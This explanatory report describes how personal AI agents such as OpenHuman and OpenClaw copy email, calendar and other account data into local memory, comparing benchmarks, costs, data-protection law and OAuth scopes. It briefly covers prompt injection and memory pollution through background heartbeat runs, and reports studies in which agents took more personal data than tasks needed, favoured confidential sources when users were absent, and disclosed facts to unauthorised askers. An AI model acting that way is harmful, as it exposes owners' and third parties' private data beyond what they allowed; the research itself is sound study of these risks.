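# AI agents that automatically copy personal account data into local memory: capabilities and risks

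## How these agents collect and store account data

A personal AI agent is a program that reads and acts in a person's accounts on their behalf, including email, calendar, chat, documents and sometimes payments. Some of these agents look things up only when their owner asks. Others log in on a schedule, copy whatever is new and keep it on the owner's computer, so last night's mail is already on disk when the owner asks about it. OpenHuman, which the company TinyHumans released as a beta in May 2026, copies data this way. OpenClaw, the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, also keeps its memory on the owner's machine, but it fills that memory with notes that a language model takes when it checks the owner's sources at intervals. Both programs are open source and change from month to month, so a description of either is accurate only as of its date.

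### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading or sending email, and carries them out through tools. The model writes a request for an action, and ordinary software performs it and returns the result to the model as text.

Everything the model takes into account in one reply has to fit into its context window, the text it can read at once. The model itself retains nothing about its user between replies. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, as of November 2026, states that the model remembers only what the program saves to disk. Long-term memory is therefore information stored in files or a database that the agent can load back into the context window in later sessions.

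An agent needs permission to access an account. OAuth is the standard for letting one application access a user's account at another service without the user sharing the password. The user approves the request on the service's own page, and the application receives an access token, a short-lived credential that gives it access to the account. It usually also receives a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire, so an agent can keep copying mail while the user is away. Every token has a scope, the set of permissions attached to it, such as reading or sending mail.

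In the context of language models, "token" also means a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that engineers use to measure the length of a document. A limit of "3,000 tokens" on a passage refers to its length, not to credentials.

The owner's instructions and the contents of the owner's mailbox both reach the model as text in the same context window, and the model can confuse the two. Prompt injection is text within content the model reads that it follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

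### One email through OpenHuman

OpenHuman runs on the desktop and, as of May 2026, connected to at least 118 services, according to its documentation index, TinyHumans' *OpenHuman*. The OAuth connections run through an outside company, Composio, according to a third-party overview, Agentic AI's *OpenHuman (TinyHumans AI)*. Once the user connects an account, background sync copies new data on a schedule, without any request from the user.

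Suppose a client writes at 9:05 to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Nothing happens until the next tick of the scheduler, at 9:20. TinyHumans' *Auto-fetch from Integrations* sets out what follows. At each tick the program goes through every active connection and opens a small record that it keeps for that connection alone. The record holds four things:

- the time of the last sync, which shows whether this service is due again;
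- a cursor, which is a bookmark for how far the last sync got, so that the program fetches only newer items;
- a set of items already taken, which catches duplicates;
- a daily budget of requests, which holds down costs and keeps the program inside the service's own limits.

If enough time has passed, the program calls the code written for that service. The Gmail code fetches a page of new messages, including the client's. If the computer was off when a sync was due, the first tick after the restart resumes from the cursor. If a sync fails, the scheduler logs the error and keeps running, because a crash would silently stop all periodic copying until the next restart.

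TinyHumans' *Memory Trees* describes how the program then processes the email. The program first converts it to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, and attaches its provenance, a record of where it came from, when, and how it was processed. It then splits the text into chunks of at most about 3,000 tokens. It computes each chunk's identifier from the chunk's content, so taking in the same text twice never creates a second copy. Next, it computes a quick first score using simple rules, without calling a language model. It saves everything in a single database transaction so that an interruption can't leave an email partly saved.

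The slower work happens in the background, where worker processes (three by default) take jobs from a queue. They score the chunk more thoroughly and identify the entities in it, such as a client, project or company. They also compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a search for "rescheduled call" can find an email that never uses those words. Depending on the settings, either a model on the device does this work or the data goes through TinyHumans' servers.

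The thorough score determines whether OpenHuman admits a chunk or drops it. OpenHuman leaves a dropped chunk out of all summaries but keeps its row in the database as a record of provenance. At least in the May 2026 design, the program therefore does not discard junk mail after scoring it.

An admitted chunk moves on into summary trees, of which there are three sorts.

- A source tree covers one Gmail label, one Slack channel or one uploaded document. New chunks collect in a buffer. When the buffer fills, or has sat too long, a model compresses it into a summary. When enough of those summaries have piled up, the model summarises them in turn, and so on upwards.
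- A topic tree covers one person, project or other entity. The program builds it only for entities that come up often, a property TinyHumans calls "hotness".
- The global tree gains one digest a day, covering everything that came in from all sources.

The client's email may end up in a summary of the inbox, a summary about the client and the daily digest. The digest's day follows Coordinated Universal Time, so for an owner in California in winter it ends at 4 p.m., and later mail counts towards the next date.

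A week later the owner asks when the client meeting is. The agent can search one source, work down through a topic, pull up a daily digest or fetch a particular chunk. The text it finds goes into the context window, and the model answers from it. Agentic AI's overview lists a memory capacity of up to a billion tokens, which would be more than 330,000 chunks of 3,000 tokens each. A model cannot read that many for each question, so it reads a summary and, if the summary looks relevant, the chunks underneath. Whether it reads the chunks matters a good deal, because they contain the text of the email, while the summary is a model's paraphrase.

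The local store is the database and files on the user's device that hold the copied data and the summaries made from it. By default, OpenHuman keeps it in a folder called `.openhuman` in the user's home directory. A database file, `chunks.db`, holds the chunks, scores, summaries and index of entities, and a second folder holds Markdown files that the owner can open in any text editor or in the note-taking program Obsidian. The owner can also write notes in the `wiki/notes` folder, which go through the same steps as Gmail messages, according to TinyHumans' *Obsidian-Style Memory*.

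Besides copying data, the program can act in the background, even if the owner connected an account only for memory. The May index lists "triggers", which are live events such as a new email or a Stripe charge. A separate triage agent classifies these events, and they can set off actions automatically. The index also lists a "subconscious loop" that reviews tasks and decides what to do about them.

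OpenHuman has changed since then. By July 2026, TinyHumans had moved the memory engine into a separate library, TinyCortex, which follows the same sequence of steps, so the design may appear in other programs. TinyHumans' release note for *OpenHuman v0.63.1* dates from late July. For anyone running a recent version, the figures above are worth checking against it.

### How often the copying happens

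A scheduler that runs every twenty minutes, or 72 times a day, copies from a service only if that service's minimum delay between syncs has passed. Because the program checks the delay only on these runs, the actual gap between syncs is the minimum rounded up to the next multiple of twenty minutes.

If a service has a 30-minute minimum between syncs and last synced at 9:00, the scheduler skips it at 9:20, when only 20 minutes have passed, and syncs it at 9:40. The service therefore syncs every 40 minutes, or 36 times a day, although its minimum is set to 30. In general, a minimum of *m* minutes gives a gap of 20 × ⌈*m*/20⌉ minutes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A five-minute minimum gives a 20-minute gap. With a minimum of exactly 20 minutes, the gap doubles to 40 if the program records when each sync finished instead of when it began, because the next tick then comes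 a few seconds too early.

These figures cover only scheduled syncs. A sync can also start immediately when a user connects a new account or when a service notifies OpenHuman of a change through a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another. These syncs update the same record, which delays the next scheduled sync. For example, if an event triggers a sync at 9:15, the service with the 30-minute minimum is not due until 9:45, and its next scheduled sync comes at 10:00.

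TinyHumans originally ran the scheduler every sixty seconds, but lengthened the interval because constant fetching and writing kept laptops visibly busy. The agent still collects the same mail, somewhat later, so a longer interval doesn't reduce the amount of data it holds.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat and memory files

In OpenClaw, the language model reads the account data itself. The program runs on the owner's machine with full access to the system, and the owner talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deployed copies above 220,000 and tests one with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. Ordinary uses are more modest. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw setup reads his Gmail and summarises the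 previous day's important messages. The setup also includes a module that tracks when his groceries expire.

The heartbeat is a periodic background run in which the agent checks its tasks and sources without the user asking. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the version of 24 January 2026, which would have handled the client's email roughly as follows. A timer starts the run, and the program sends the model a heartbeat prompt, which the model processes much like any other message from the user. A file called `HEARTBEAT.md` lists what to check. The model calls its email tool and reads the client's message. If it judges that the owner should know, it writes an alert, which appears in the chat. If not, it replies with a fixed code, `HEARTBEAT_OK`, which the program hides. By default, the chat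 window doesn't show the prompt, the tool calls or their results.

This run takes place in the owner's main session, the same conversation in which the owner types. Zhang and colleagues see why a product would be designed this way, since a background check may need to tell the owner something. But the email's text is now in the conversation's context, so it is part of the model's input when the owner next asks a question, and the owner may never have seen that email.

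OpenClaw keeps information between sessions in plain files. At the start of each session it loads several of them into the context window, including `AGENTS.md` (rules of behaviour), `SOUL.md` (the agent's persona), `USER.md` (facts about the owner) and `MEMORY.md` (long-term knowledge). The agent can also edit these files. In the January version, it wrote to memory when the owner asked or on its own initiative. Depending on the settings, a model also chose which parts of the session to save to long-term memory before the program compressed the older part of a conversation that had grown too long for the context window. A line about Thursday's meeting could get into the files in any of these ways, including after a heartbeat that the owner never noticed.

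The developers have since changed much of this. In OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, as of October 2026, the run still happens in the main session by default and still occurs every thirty minutes, or every hour for owners who connect to Anthropic's models by OAuth or a similar token. Quiet runs remain hidden from the chat, though the session's stored transcript can contain them. The checklist, which OpenClaw still kept in `HEARTBEAT.md` in April, has moved to a private note in the program's database. A fresh installation no longer searches old conversations for work. Owners who want regular checks of their inbox or calendar have to set them up, normally as separate scheduled jobs.

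Owners can also run each heartbeat in a fresh session, which keeps the earlier conversation out of its context. This setting is off by default. The developers recommend it mainly because it costs less. A run that includes the full conversation history can use about 100,000 tokens, while an isolated run uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 runs a day, the setting can cut usage from about 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000.

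The rules for writing memory have changed more than the heartbeat has. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* (July 2026) describes a design in which the agent writes its observations into dated daily notes, and a scheduled background process called "dreaming" decides what moves from there into `MEMORY.md`. Dreaming ranks candidates by factors that include how often and in how many contexts the agent has looked them up, and a candidate has to pass a threshold on several measures. A model then merges the candidates that pass into the existing file. Each entry in the memory index is labeled by origin: the owner, the agent working from the owner's words, an outside source, or the program itself. Dreaming cannot move entries from outside sources into `MEMORY.md`, however often the agent retrieves them, and it takes no candidates from heartbeat sessions. According to the November documentation, the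 default heartbeat prompt involves no memory upkeep.

In this later design, the client's message would stay in the daily notes and transcripts, if the agent kept any of it, and the agent would have to search for it. Search favours recent entries by halving an entry's weight every thirty days, so a three-month-old note has an eighth of its original weight, other things being equal.

Anyone judging an OpenClaw installation needs to know its version first, because findings about the January program may not apply to the November one. The newer rules are the developers' description of how the program should work, which is weaker evidence than a test of how it actually works.

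The two programs also differ in what they keep. OpenHuman copies every new item it fetches before a model summarises it, so an email that no summary mentions is still on disk in full. In OpenClaw, a model reads the items first, and the program keeps mostly what the model writes down, along with transcripts of its sessions. OpenClaw's store will usually be far smaller and easier to read through, but more of it is in the model's own words.

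### Agents that work from data held elsewhere

An assistant can use a great deal of personal data without storing any of it on the user's computer. Google's Personal Intelligence, for example, lets the Gemini assistant draw on a person's Google data. In Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, a user asks Gemini to book a service appointment for the family minivan, and Gemini already has the car's model and the home address. Google argues for the product on the grounds that it already holds the user's mail, photos, files and payment cards, so the user need not send them anywhere else. The tasks run in Google's data centres on a virtual machine, a simulated computer reserved for that user's account. The user therefore has no local store to protect or inspect, and depends on the controls that Google provides.

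Most of the large companies' agents in late 2026 also run in the cloud. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI released Dots three weeks later. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, each has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user leaves. The user can link services such as email and a calendar to Muse, or give a Dot access to files on a local computer. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* reports that Google's Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Drive and Calendar, even when the user's device is off. It is now called Gemini Tasks, according to Blaze Media's *What exactly are AI agents, and how much can you trust them?*, which also lists xAI's Grok Bot. On 21 October, Anthropic presented Claude Duet, which reviews mail and calendar, for professionals and small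 businesses. Expansión's *Las diferentes "razas" de agentes de IA* (2026) describes it as a preview with a waiting list in the United States.

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is the main alternative to OpenClaw and OpenHuman among agents that people run on their own machines. The Decoder's *Nous Research releases Hermes Desktop, an open-source AI agent for every platform* reports that the agent is open source, has persistent memory and works through chat applications and email. Hermes Agent also has a heartbeat, but the term has a narrower meaning there. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes it as a single recurring instruction that the user attaches to the current conversation, while ordinary scheduled jobs each start in a fresh session.

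Things can go wrong at several points when an agent keeps a local store. Before any data is copied, someone has to decide whether the agent should copy an account in advance or look things up as needed, and which data it should collect. Other risks involve the credentials that open the accounts, the store itself, and any data that leaves the device from it. Incoming content may be false or hostile. The agent also makes errors of its own, which can affect later decisions through its memory, and it can send messages and take other actions. The owner has to be able to see, correct and delete what the agent holds.

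## Copying data in advance or looking it up when needed

An owner who connects Gmail to an agent can let it copy the mailbox continuously or have it search Gmail only when a question comes up. The owner can also combine the two, for example by copying two project folders locally and searching Gmail live for everything else.

Choosing between copying data in advance and looking it up when needed involves deciding where to keep the text and when the model should process it. OpenHuman copies everything to the owner's computer and summarises it in advance. A program could instead copy the mail but not process it until someone asks a question. Most published tests compare ways of preparing text, and few help decide where to keep it.

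### The case for copying

TinyHumans argues that most assistants start working only after the user asks, whereas OpenHuman has the answer to "what landed in my inbox overnight?" ready beforehand. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from mathematics problems that preparing in advance helps. It split each problem into background and a question, and had a model write notes on the background before seeing the question. With the notes, models needed about a fifth of the computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. The gain was largest when the question was easy to predict from the background. A request for a morning briefing is much easier to predict than a question about what the plumber charged two years ago.

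A local store is also quick to search. *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured 8 to 87 milliseconds per search on a small desktop computer built for AI. The best agent tested in *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) often took 10 to 15 minutes to answer a question by exploring a person's files. That time includes the model's reading and reasoning, which a local store shortens only if some of that work was done in advance.

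Another argument for copying data in advance is that it can link information across services. OpenHuman's topic trees bring together mail, chat and documents about one client, whereas an agent that looks data up when needed has to work out which services to search. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated desktop with 17 logged-in web applications, including email, a calendar, chat and a bank, using 184 tasks modelled on requests from OpenClaw users. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 66% of tasks that involved one application and 36% of those that involved seven or more. Across all six models, most failures came from stopping too early or skipping an application that the task required. A summary that already links the services might prevent some of those omissions, but *MyPCBench* did not test one. The agents also had to operate the applications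 largely through screenshots and clicks, which adds errors, and stronger models have come out since.

Agents that run all the time can alert users without being asked. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* (September 2026), a reviewer describes how Meta's agent, Muse, found an important message he had missed, helped him draft a reply and sent it. This is one person's experience, and Muse runs in the cloud. OpenClaw's heartbeat can produce similar alerts. An agent that sends such alerts needs to check regularly and keep a short list of what it has already reported, but it doesn't need an archive.

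Copying can also reduce requests to a service, because the program fetches each message once and answers later questions from disk. This helps only if the owner asks often, since background sync keeps making requests even on days when nobody asks anything. Copying also gives the owner ordinary files that work offline and remain readable after the agent is gone.

### The case for live search

A live search returns the current state of the account, but a local copy can be out of date. If a client moves a meeting a minute after a sync, the copy shows the old time until the next sync. This delay hardly matters for a summary of last month's correspondence, but it matters for a bank balance, a free slot in a calendar or a contract that two people are editing.

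The service also checks on each request whether the account may see the item. If a colleague withdraws access to a shared document, live search no longer returns it, but a copy made the day before stays readable until it is deleted. Any restriction on reading that copy depends on the agent.

Zhang and Ma found models very poor at enforcing such restrictions. They simulated 50 people over 15 days and had models act as one person's assistant while someone else asked for a fact that person wasn't meant to have. When given the relevant passages, the models disclosed the fact in 75–99% of the cases where they should have declined. Explicitly labeling access as denied in the prompt barely helped. The models were fairly small and publicly downloadable, and larger ones may do better. Live search would not prevent this leak either, because the service checks the owner's rights and has no information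 about who will receive the agent's answer.

Live search also avoids creating a second copy of the mailbox that must be protected. However, session transcripts can still contain whatever the agent read, and the agent still holds the credentials that open the accounts.

### Tests on chat histories

Most long-term memory benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers) consist of a long chat history and questions about it. Researchers use them to compare a memory system, which extracts notes in advance, with a model that either reads the entire history in its context window ("long context") or searches the original text for relevant passages ("plain retrieval").

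*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared long context with Mem0, an open-source system that reduces conversations to short facts, using GPT-5-mini to answer the questions in both cases. On LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about histories of roughly 100,000 tokens, Mem0 scored 49.0% and long context scored 82.4%. Mem0 had compressed these histories about 35 to 1. For a question about the number of days between two museum visits, it had stored only that the user liked art-themed day trips. The gap was much smaller on PersonaMem v2, where the questions are about stable traits and preferences.

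Newer memory systems do far better on the same benchmark. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval with GPT-5.5, and 92.2% with a model that costs about a twentieth as much per question. Because GPT-5-mini is a weaker model, these scores don't establish that using notes is better than reading everything, but they do show that a memory system need not lose as much as Mem0 did.

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of preparing text in advance against searching it on demand. It compared eight memory systems, a long-context baseline and a search agent that keeps the text in plain files and uses simple search and read commands. The search agent had the best average rank across the tests. It did poorly on LoCoMo, a set of questions about personal conversations that fit entirely in the context window,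 and did best on a collection of 9,811 Wikipedia passages that was too large to read at once. A mailbox of several years is similar in size to the Wikipedia collection, though its contents are more like the conversations.

Chen and colleagues also looked at why prepared memory failed on 60 questions about logs of agents' work. One system, HippoRAG, had kept the information needed for only 10% of them. Another, PlugMem, stored the original text beside its notes and held the answer to 98%, but its fixed retrieval step often failed to find the right passage. OpenHuman also keeps the original text, so it should avoid losing information the way HippoRAG did. It can still miss the right passage, as PlugMem did, if the model stops at a summary and doesn't read the original.

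Good recall does not necessarily make an agent better at completing tasks. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a move towards benchmarks in which agents act on what they remember. Chen and colleagues used three such benchmarks, covering household tasks, shopping and travel planning, and found that most methods scored about the same after accounting for random variation.

Zhang and Ma's results are useful to people who run small models on their own machines. With an eight-billion-parameter model, ordinary keyword search averaged 38.9% across six kinds of task. MemSearch, a dedicated memory store, averaged 38.1%, and Memobase, which extracts user profiles, averaged 24.0%. Giving the model exactly the right passages raised the average to 58.1%, while using keyword search with a model four times the size improved on the smaller model's keyword-search score by less than two points.

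### Tests on email, files and phone records

There is less evidence on the kinds of data these agents actually copy. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tests retrieval over real email, one person's inbox at a time, using 400 questions from EnronQA, a benchmark built on the email archive of the energy company Enron. It studies how variation in communication disrupts retrieval, so it doesn't settle when an agent should copy email in advance.

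*LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems with 2,003 questions about ten simulated people, each with a year of text messages, calls, calendar entries, notes and health records. The best system, MemOS, answered 55.2% correctly. Hindsight, which scores about 90% on chat benchmarks, answered only 41.0%, so high scores on chat histories don't necessarily carry over to mixed personal data. MemU did much worse than either, mainly because it often wrote summaries too brief to capture the detail. But *LifeBench* includes no baseline that reads or searches the original records, so its scores don't show whether the memory systems helped.

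Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three collections of personal files assembled from real users' data. The collections totaled 42.4 gigabytes and included documents, photos, recordings, calendars and emails. Standard retrieval from an index built in advance answered 30.2% of factual questions, while ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened folders and files as it went, answered 62.8%. On questions about habits and preferences, the scores were 26.7% and 48.3%.

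Part of that lead comes from the model. Two weaker models exploring the files from a command line scored 11.5% and 23.3% on the factual questions, below the simple index. The best agent's scores ranged from 90.3% on a legal executive's orderly documents to 31.2% on a student's files, and it once attributed a pet's health routine to the owner. Exploring files at question time therefore seems worthwhile with a strong model but doubtful with a weak one. The result supports reading the original files over relying on one pass through an index, wherever the files are stored.

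| Test | Data | Prepared in advance | Read or searched at question time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, LongMemEval | Chats | 49.0% | 82.4% (long context) |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, LoCoMo | Chats | 57.7% | 92.9% (long context) |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, PersonaMem v2 | Chats | 62.5% | 69.8% (long context) |
| Chen and colleagues, LoCoMo | Chats | 66.5% (best system) | 61.5% (long context), 45.0% (search agent) |
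| Chen and colleagues, HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 83.5% (best system) | 58.0% (long context), 87.5% (search agent) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Simulated phone records | 55.2% (best system) | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, factual questions | Personal files | 30.2% | 62.8% (best agent) |
| Jang and colleagues | Simulated accounts | Not tested | 55.4% (best model) |

None of these tests compares a standing copy with live search using the same agent and the same email, calendar and chat accounts. Scores from different rows are not comparable either, because the tasks and models differ.

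### Token use on a day with 200 new items

Suppose 200 new items arrive in a day, averaging 500 tokens each, for a total of 100,000 tokens. Suppose also that the owner asks five questions that day, and that each model call to answer a question needs 1,000 tokens for instructions, the question and the answer.

If the model reads every item once and writes summaries a tenth as long, the daily processing takes 110,000 tokens. Real systems can use more. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, Mem0 used 164.2 million tokens on 500 histories averaging 101,601 tokens, or about 3.2 tokens per token of history. At that rate, the day's mail would take 323,000 tokens. Each answer also needs about 1,000 tokens of retrieved notes, so five answers add 10,000 tokens.

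If a model using live search reads 20 full items per question in a single round, it uses 11,000 tokens per question. If it instead searches four times, finding five items each time and rereading everything it has found so far, it uses 29,000.

| Method | Tokens for the day | Break-even against one-round search | Break-even against four-round search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, each item read once | 120,000 | 13 questions a day | 5 questions a day |
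| Copying, at Mem0's rate | 333,000 | 36 questions a day | 12 questions a day |
| Live search, one round | 55,000 | – | – |
| Live search, four rounds | 145,000 | – | – |

Copying breaks even when the number of questions per day reaches *W* / (*s* − *r*), where *W* is the number of tokens used for daily processing, *s* the number for a live answer and *r* the number for an answer from memory. Above that point, copying uses fewer tokens. For the first row and one-round search, the break-even point is 110,000 / (11,000 − 2,000), or just over 12 questions.

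Chen and colleagues found a similarly wide range when they measured token use on agent logs. LightMem, which builds a light index, used fewer tokens in total than their search agent after about two questions on the same material, and HippoRAG did so after about 32.

Prices can reverse the result. Lin and colleagues count a token used while someone waits as ten times as expensive as one used in advance. On that assumption, copying costs less than one-round search from the second question of the day, or from the fourth at Mem0's rate. Discounts for repeated text favor search instead. OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal price for input that the model has recently processed, which would reduce the four-round search to the equivalent of about 77,500 full-price tokens.

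Summaries account for nearly all the cost of copying in this example. Saving the original text and building a keyword index requires no language model. Embeddings are also cheap. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid about four cents for them, compared with $21.76 for extracting facts. An owner can get quick local search for about the same number of tokens as live search, but an unsummarised copy needs just as much protection as a summarised one.

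### Tasks that justify a standing copy

A copy with prepared summaries is most useful when users repeatedly ask similar questions about the same material. Examples are a daily briefing, the state of a long project spread over mail, chat and documents, or a year of dealings with one client. The questions are predictable, the same preparation helps answer many of them, and live agents did worst when searching several services at once. A plain copy without summaries is enough for working offline or with a service that has poor search or strict request limits.

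Keeping a local copy of an account is hard to justify if the agent only needs it to find a booking reference or an old attachment, or if the owner asks about the account twice a year. The copy may also be out of date, so even an agent with a full archive should check the live account when it needs current information, such as before it accepts a meeting or makes a payment.

Programs are not yet good at telling lasting projects from passing ones. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 users whose memory could hold only 200 entries. When the program knew which conversations belonged to long-running projects and stored only those, it retained much more of the important information. When a model had to judge this for itself, the best method improved results only slightly, and it tended to keep storing conversations after a project had ended. A laptop's disk can hold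 far more than 200 entries, but choosing what to store is just as difficult. Until programs get better at this, the owner is better placed to choose. The owner can start with live search, add a copy of a folder or channel when the same questions keep returning to it, and stop the copying when the project ends.

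## Deciding which data to collect

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. An owner who copies two project folders instead of the whole mailbox is practising it. European law requires this of organisations but largely exempts people who run an agent purely for their private lives. They still have a practical reason to do it, because data that the agent never collected can't leak from the computer or end up in a message to the wrong person.

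### Purpose, necessity and time limits in European law

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The UK GDPR uses the same wording. "Adequate" matters too, though most discussion is about "necessary". An agent that copies only the first message of a thread may report a meeting date that a later message changed.

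Which data is necessary depends on the purpose. Article 5(1)(b) (purpose limitation) requires an organisation to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(e) (storage limitation) lets it keep data that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. The organisation therefore has to name the purpose first, then work out which data the purpose needs and for how long.

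Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) of an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, which exposes every guest, or ask the organiser about that one name. The AEPD also considers which data each step of a task requires. An agent answering an email can check the grammar without the recipient's name. It needs the name to send the reply, but doesn't need to analyse the text for that step.

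### Agents with no fixed purpose

A payroll program needs a definite list of data, such as names, hours and bank details, but a personal agent meant to help with anything has no such list. Any email might turn out to be necessary for a later request, so a rule to collect only necessary data excludes nothing. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "semantic boundary problem" for the difficulty of working out which data a request in ordinary language requires. It also lists as unsolved the related problem of giving an agent only the tool permissions it needs, without burdening the user, when the exact data a task requires isn't known at the start.

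One argument for collecting data broadly is that context is itself the purpose. Some of the people the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted for *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026) favoured giving an agent wide access from the start, because context helps it learn, perform better and give more personal results. Others thought people might grant access to more data gradually, as the agent proved reliable.

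The argument for wide access has some merit, because what is worth keeping differs from person to person. An example from In and colleagues compares a user who asks about travel out of passing curiosity with one who is planning a honeymoon over many months. A rule about travel questions written in advance will suit one of them badly.

The ICO tells organisations not to give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover every potential operation. The AEPD says that using an agent is not a purpose in itself. On either view, an organisation could not justify copying a whole mailbox by saying that the agent works better with more data.

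Owners can test the claim on their own data by asking what the agent would do worse without a particular account. For example, a morning briefing on open projects would be worse without the project mail and the calendar, but not without messages from the pharmacy. After a month of use, owners can remove any account that hasn't contributed to an answer.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) suggests that models need less personal data than they usually get. It measured how much personal detail could be removed from a prompt before the answers got worse, and found that more capable models needed less. But the models were poor at predicting which details could be removed, which is a reason for the owner, rather than the agent, to choose what to collect. The study tested single prompts rather than mailboxes.

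An agent that does need broad context can also get it through live search, without copying everything.

### Whether agents keep to the data a task needs

Two 2026 studies found that agents often took more data than their tasks required, which makes broad access a greater concern.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on ten models on 1,182 simulated tasks from 16 fields, including healthcare and finance. Before running any model, the researchers defined the minimum data for each task, counting an item as necessary only if the task failed without it. They then checked what the agent's tools returned. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory values and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which also contained a national identity number and a home address. In other tasks, the unnecessary data was an unrelated file, records from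 outside the relevant period, or a list of purchases from which the model could infer a pregnancy.

All ten models sometimes took excess data, from 6.8% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama completed only 54% of its tasks, so its low rate partly reflects its limited ability. Models that completed more tasks generally took more excess data. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception. It completed 86% of tasks and took excess data in 21%, so a model can be useful without taking the most excess data.

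Five of the models were also tested with an instruction to respect privacy. Excess collection fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every model, the rate stayed above half its original level.

These rates depend on a strict minimum. An assistant that opened a second file to confirm a figure counted as taking too much, although many people would call that careful. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

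In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested which source agents choose when confidential data offers no advantage. Each of the 55 tasks lacked one fact, and the agent could get the same fact by asking the user, checking a public source or opening a confidential account. To book a ride from the airport, for example, the agent could find the arrival terminal on a public flight-tracking page or in the user's travel account, next to passport details. The researchers tested five publicly downloadable models and varied the order of the options so that position could not explain the choice.

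On average, the agents opened the confidential source in 30% of the runs in which they completed the task. Telling them in the system prompt that the user was unavailable raised this rate to 45%, even though the public source was still there. A general instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30% rate by about one percentage point. Labels marking each source's sensitivity lowered it by seven points, and combining the instruction with the labels lowered it by fifteen.

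The result for absent users matters most for background agents, since their owners are usually away when they run. Neither study tested a background sync. When a program copies a mailbox on a schedule, there is no task to determine which data it needs, and only the program's settings limit what it takes. An owner who wants firm limits therefore has to set them where the model can't override them: in the choice of accounts, in the permissions, and in filters that run before the model sees any data.

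### Accounts and permissions

The broadest choice is which accounts to connect. If the owner never connects an account, its data needs no filter or deletion date. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), the ICO and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority remind users that they don't have to connect every account an agent suggests, and recommend starting with limited access.

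Next come the scopes of each connection. The application decides which scopes to request, and the owner sees them on the approval page. For Gmail, Google lists these among others:

| Gmail scope | What it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Seeing labels and headers, such as sender, date and subject | The text of messages |
| `gmail.readonly` | Reading all messages and settings | Sending, changing or deleting |
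| `gmail.modify` | Reading, writing and sending | Permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| Full access | All of the above, plus immediate permanent deletion | Nothing of note |

An agent that reminds its owner about unanswered messages could work with only the `gmail.metadata` scope. It would still see who writes to the owner, how often and with what subject lines, which can be revealing when the sender is a clinic or a divorce lawyer. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts `gmail.metadata` in the same class as scopes that give access to the full text of messages.

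An agent that summarises mail needs `gmail.readonly`, and needs `gmail.modify` only if it also changes the mailbox. Few agents need full access, which Google tells developers to request only if their program must delete mail permanently. However, any program that connects through IMAP, an older standard for fetching mail, needs full access. An owner who wants a read-only agent therefore needs one that uses Gmail's own programming interface.

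Gmail's permission scopes are too broad in two ways. Every scope that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send mail, so an agent that prepares replies for approval also has permission to send them. No scope limits reading to one label, one sender or the past year. Some scopes apply only while the user has an add-on open inside Gmail, but a program that copies mail overnight can't use them.

Some other services offer narrower access. Google Drive has a scope that covers only the files the user opens or selects with the application, and Google Calendar has one that shows when the owner is busy but not why.

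Because of these gaps, a token can permit access to much more data than the program copies. An agent set to copy the messages under one label may hold a token for the entire mailbox, and anyone who steals that token gets access to all of it.

An owner who wants Google to enforce the limit can create a second Gmail account, set up a filter in the original account that forwards selected mail to it, and connect the agent only to the second account. The filter forwards only new incoming mail, so the owner has to move older messages by hand, and the second account will not contain the owner's replies.

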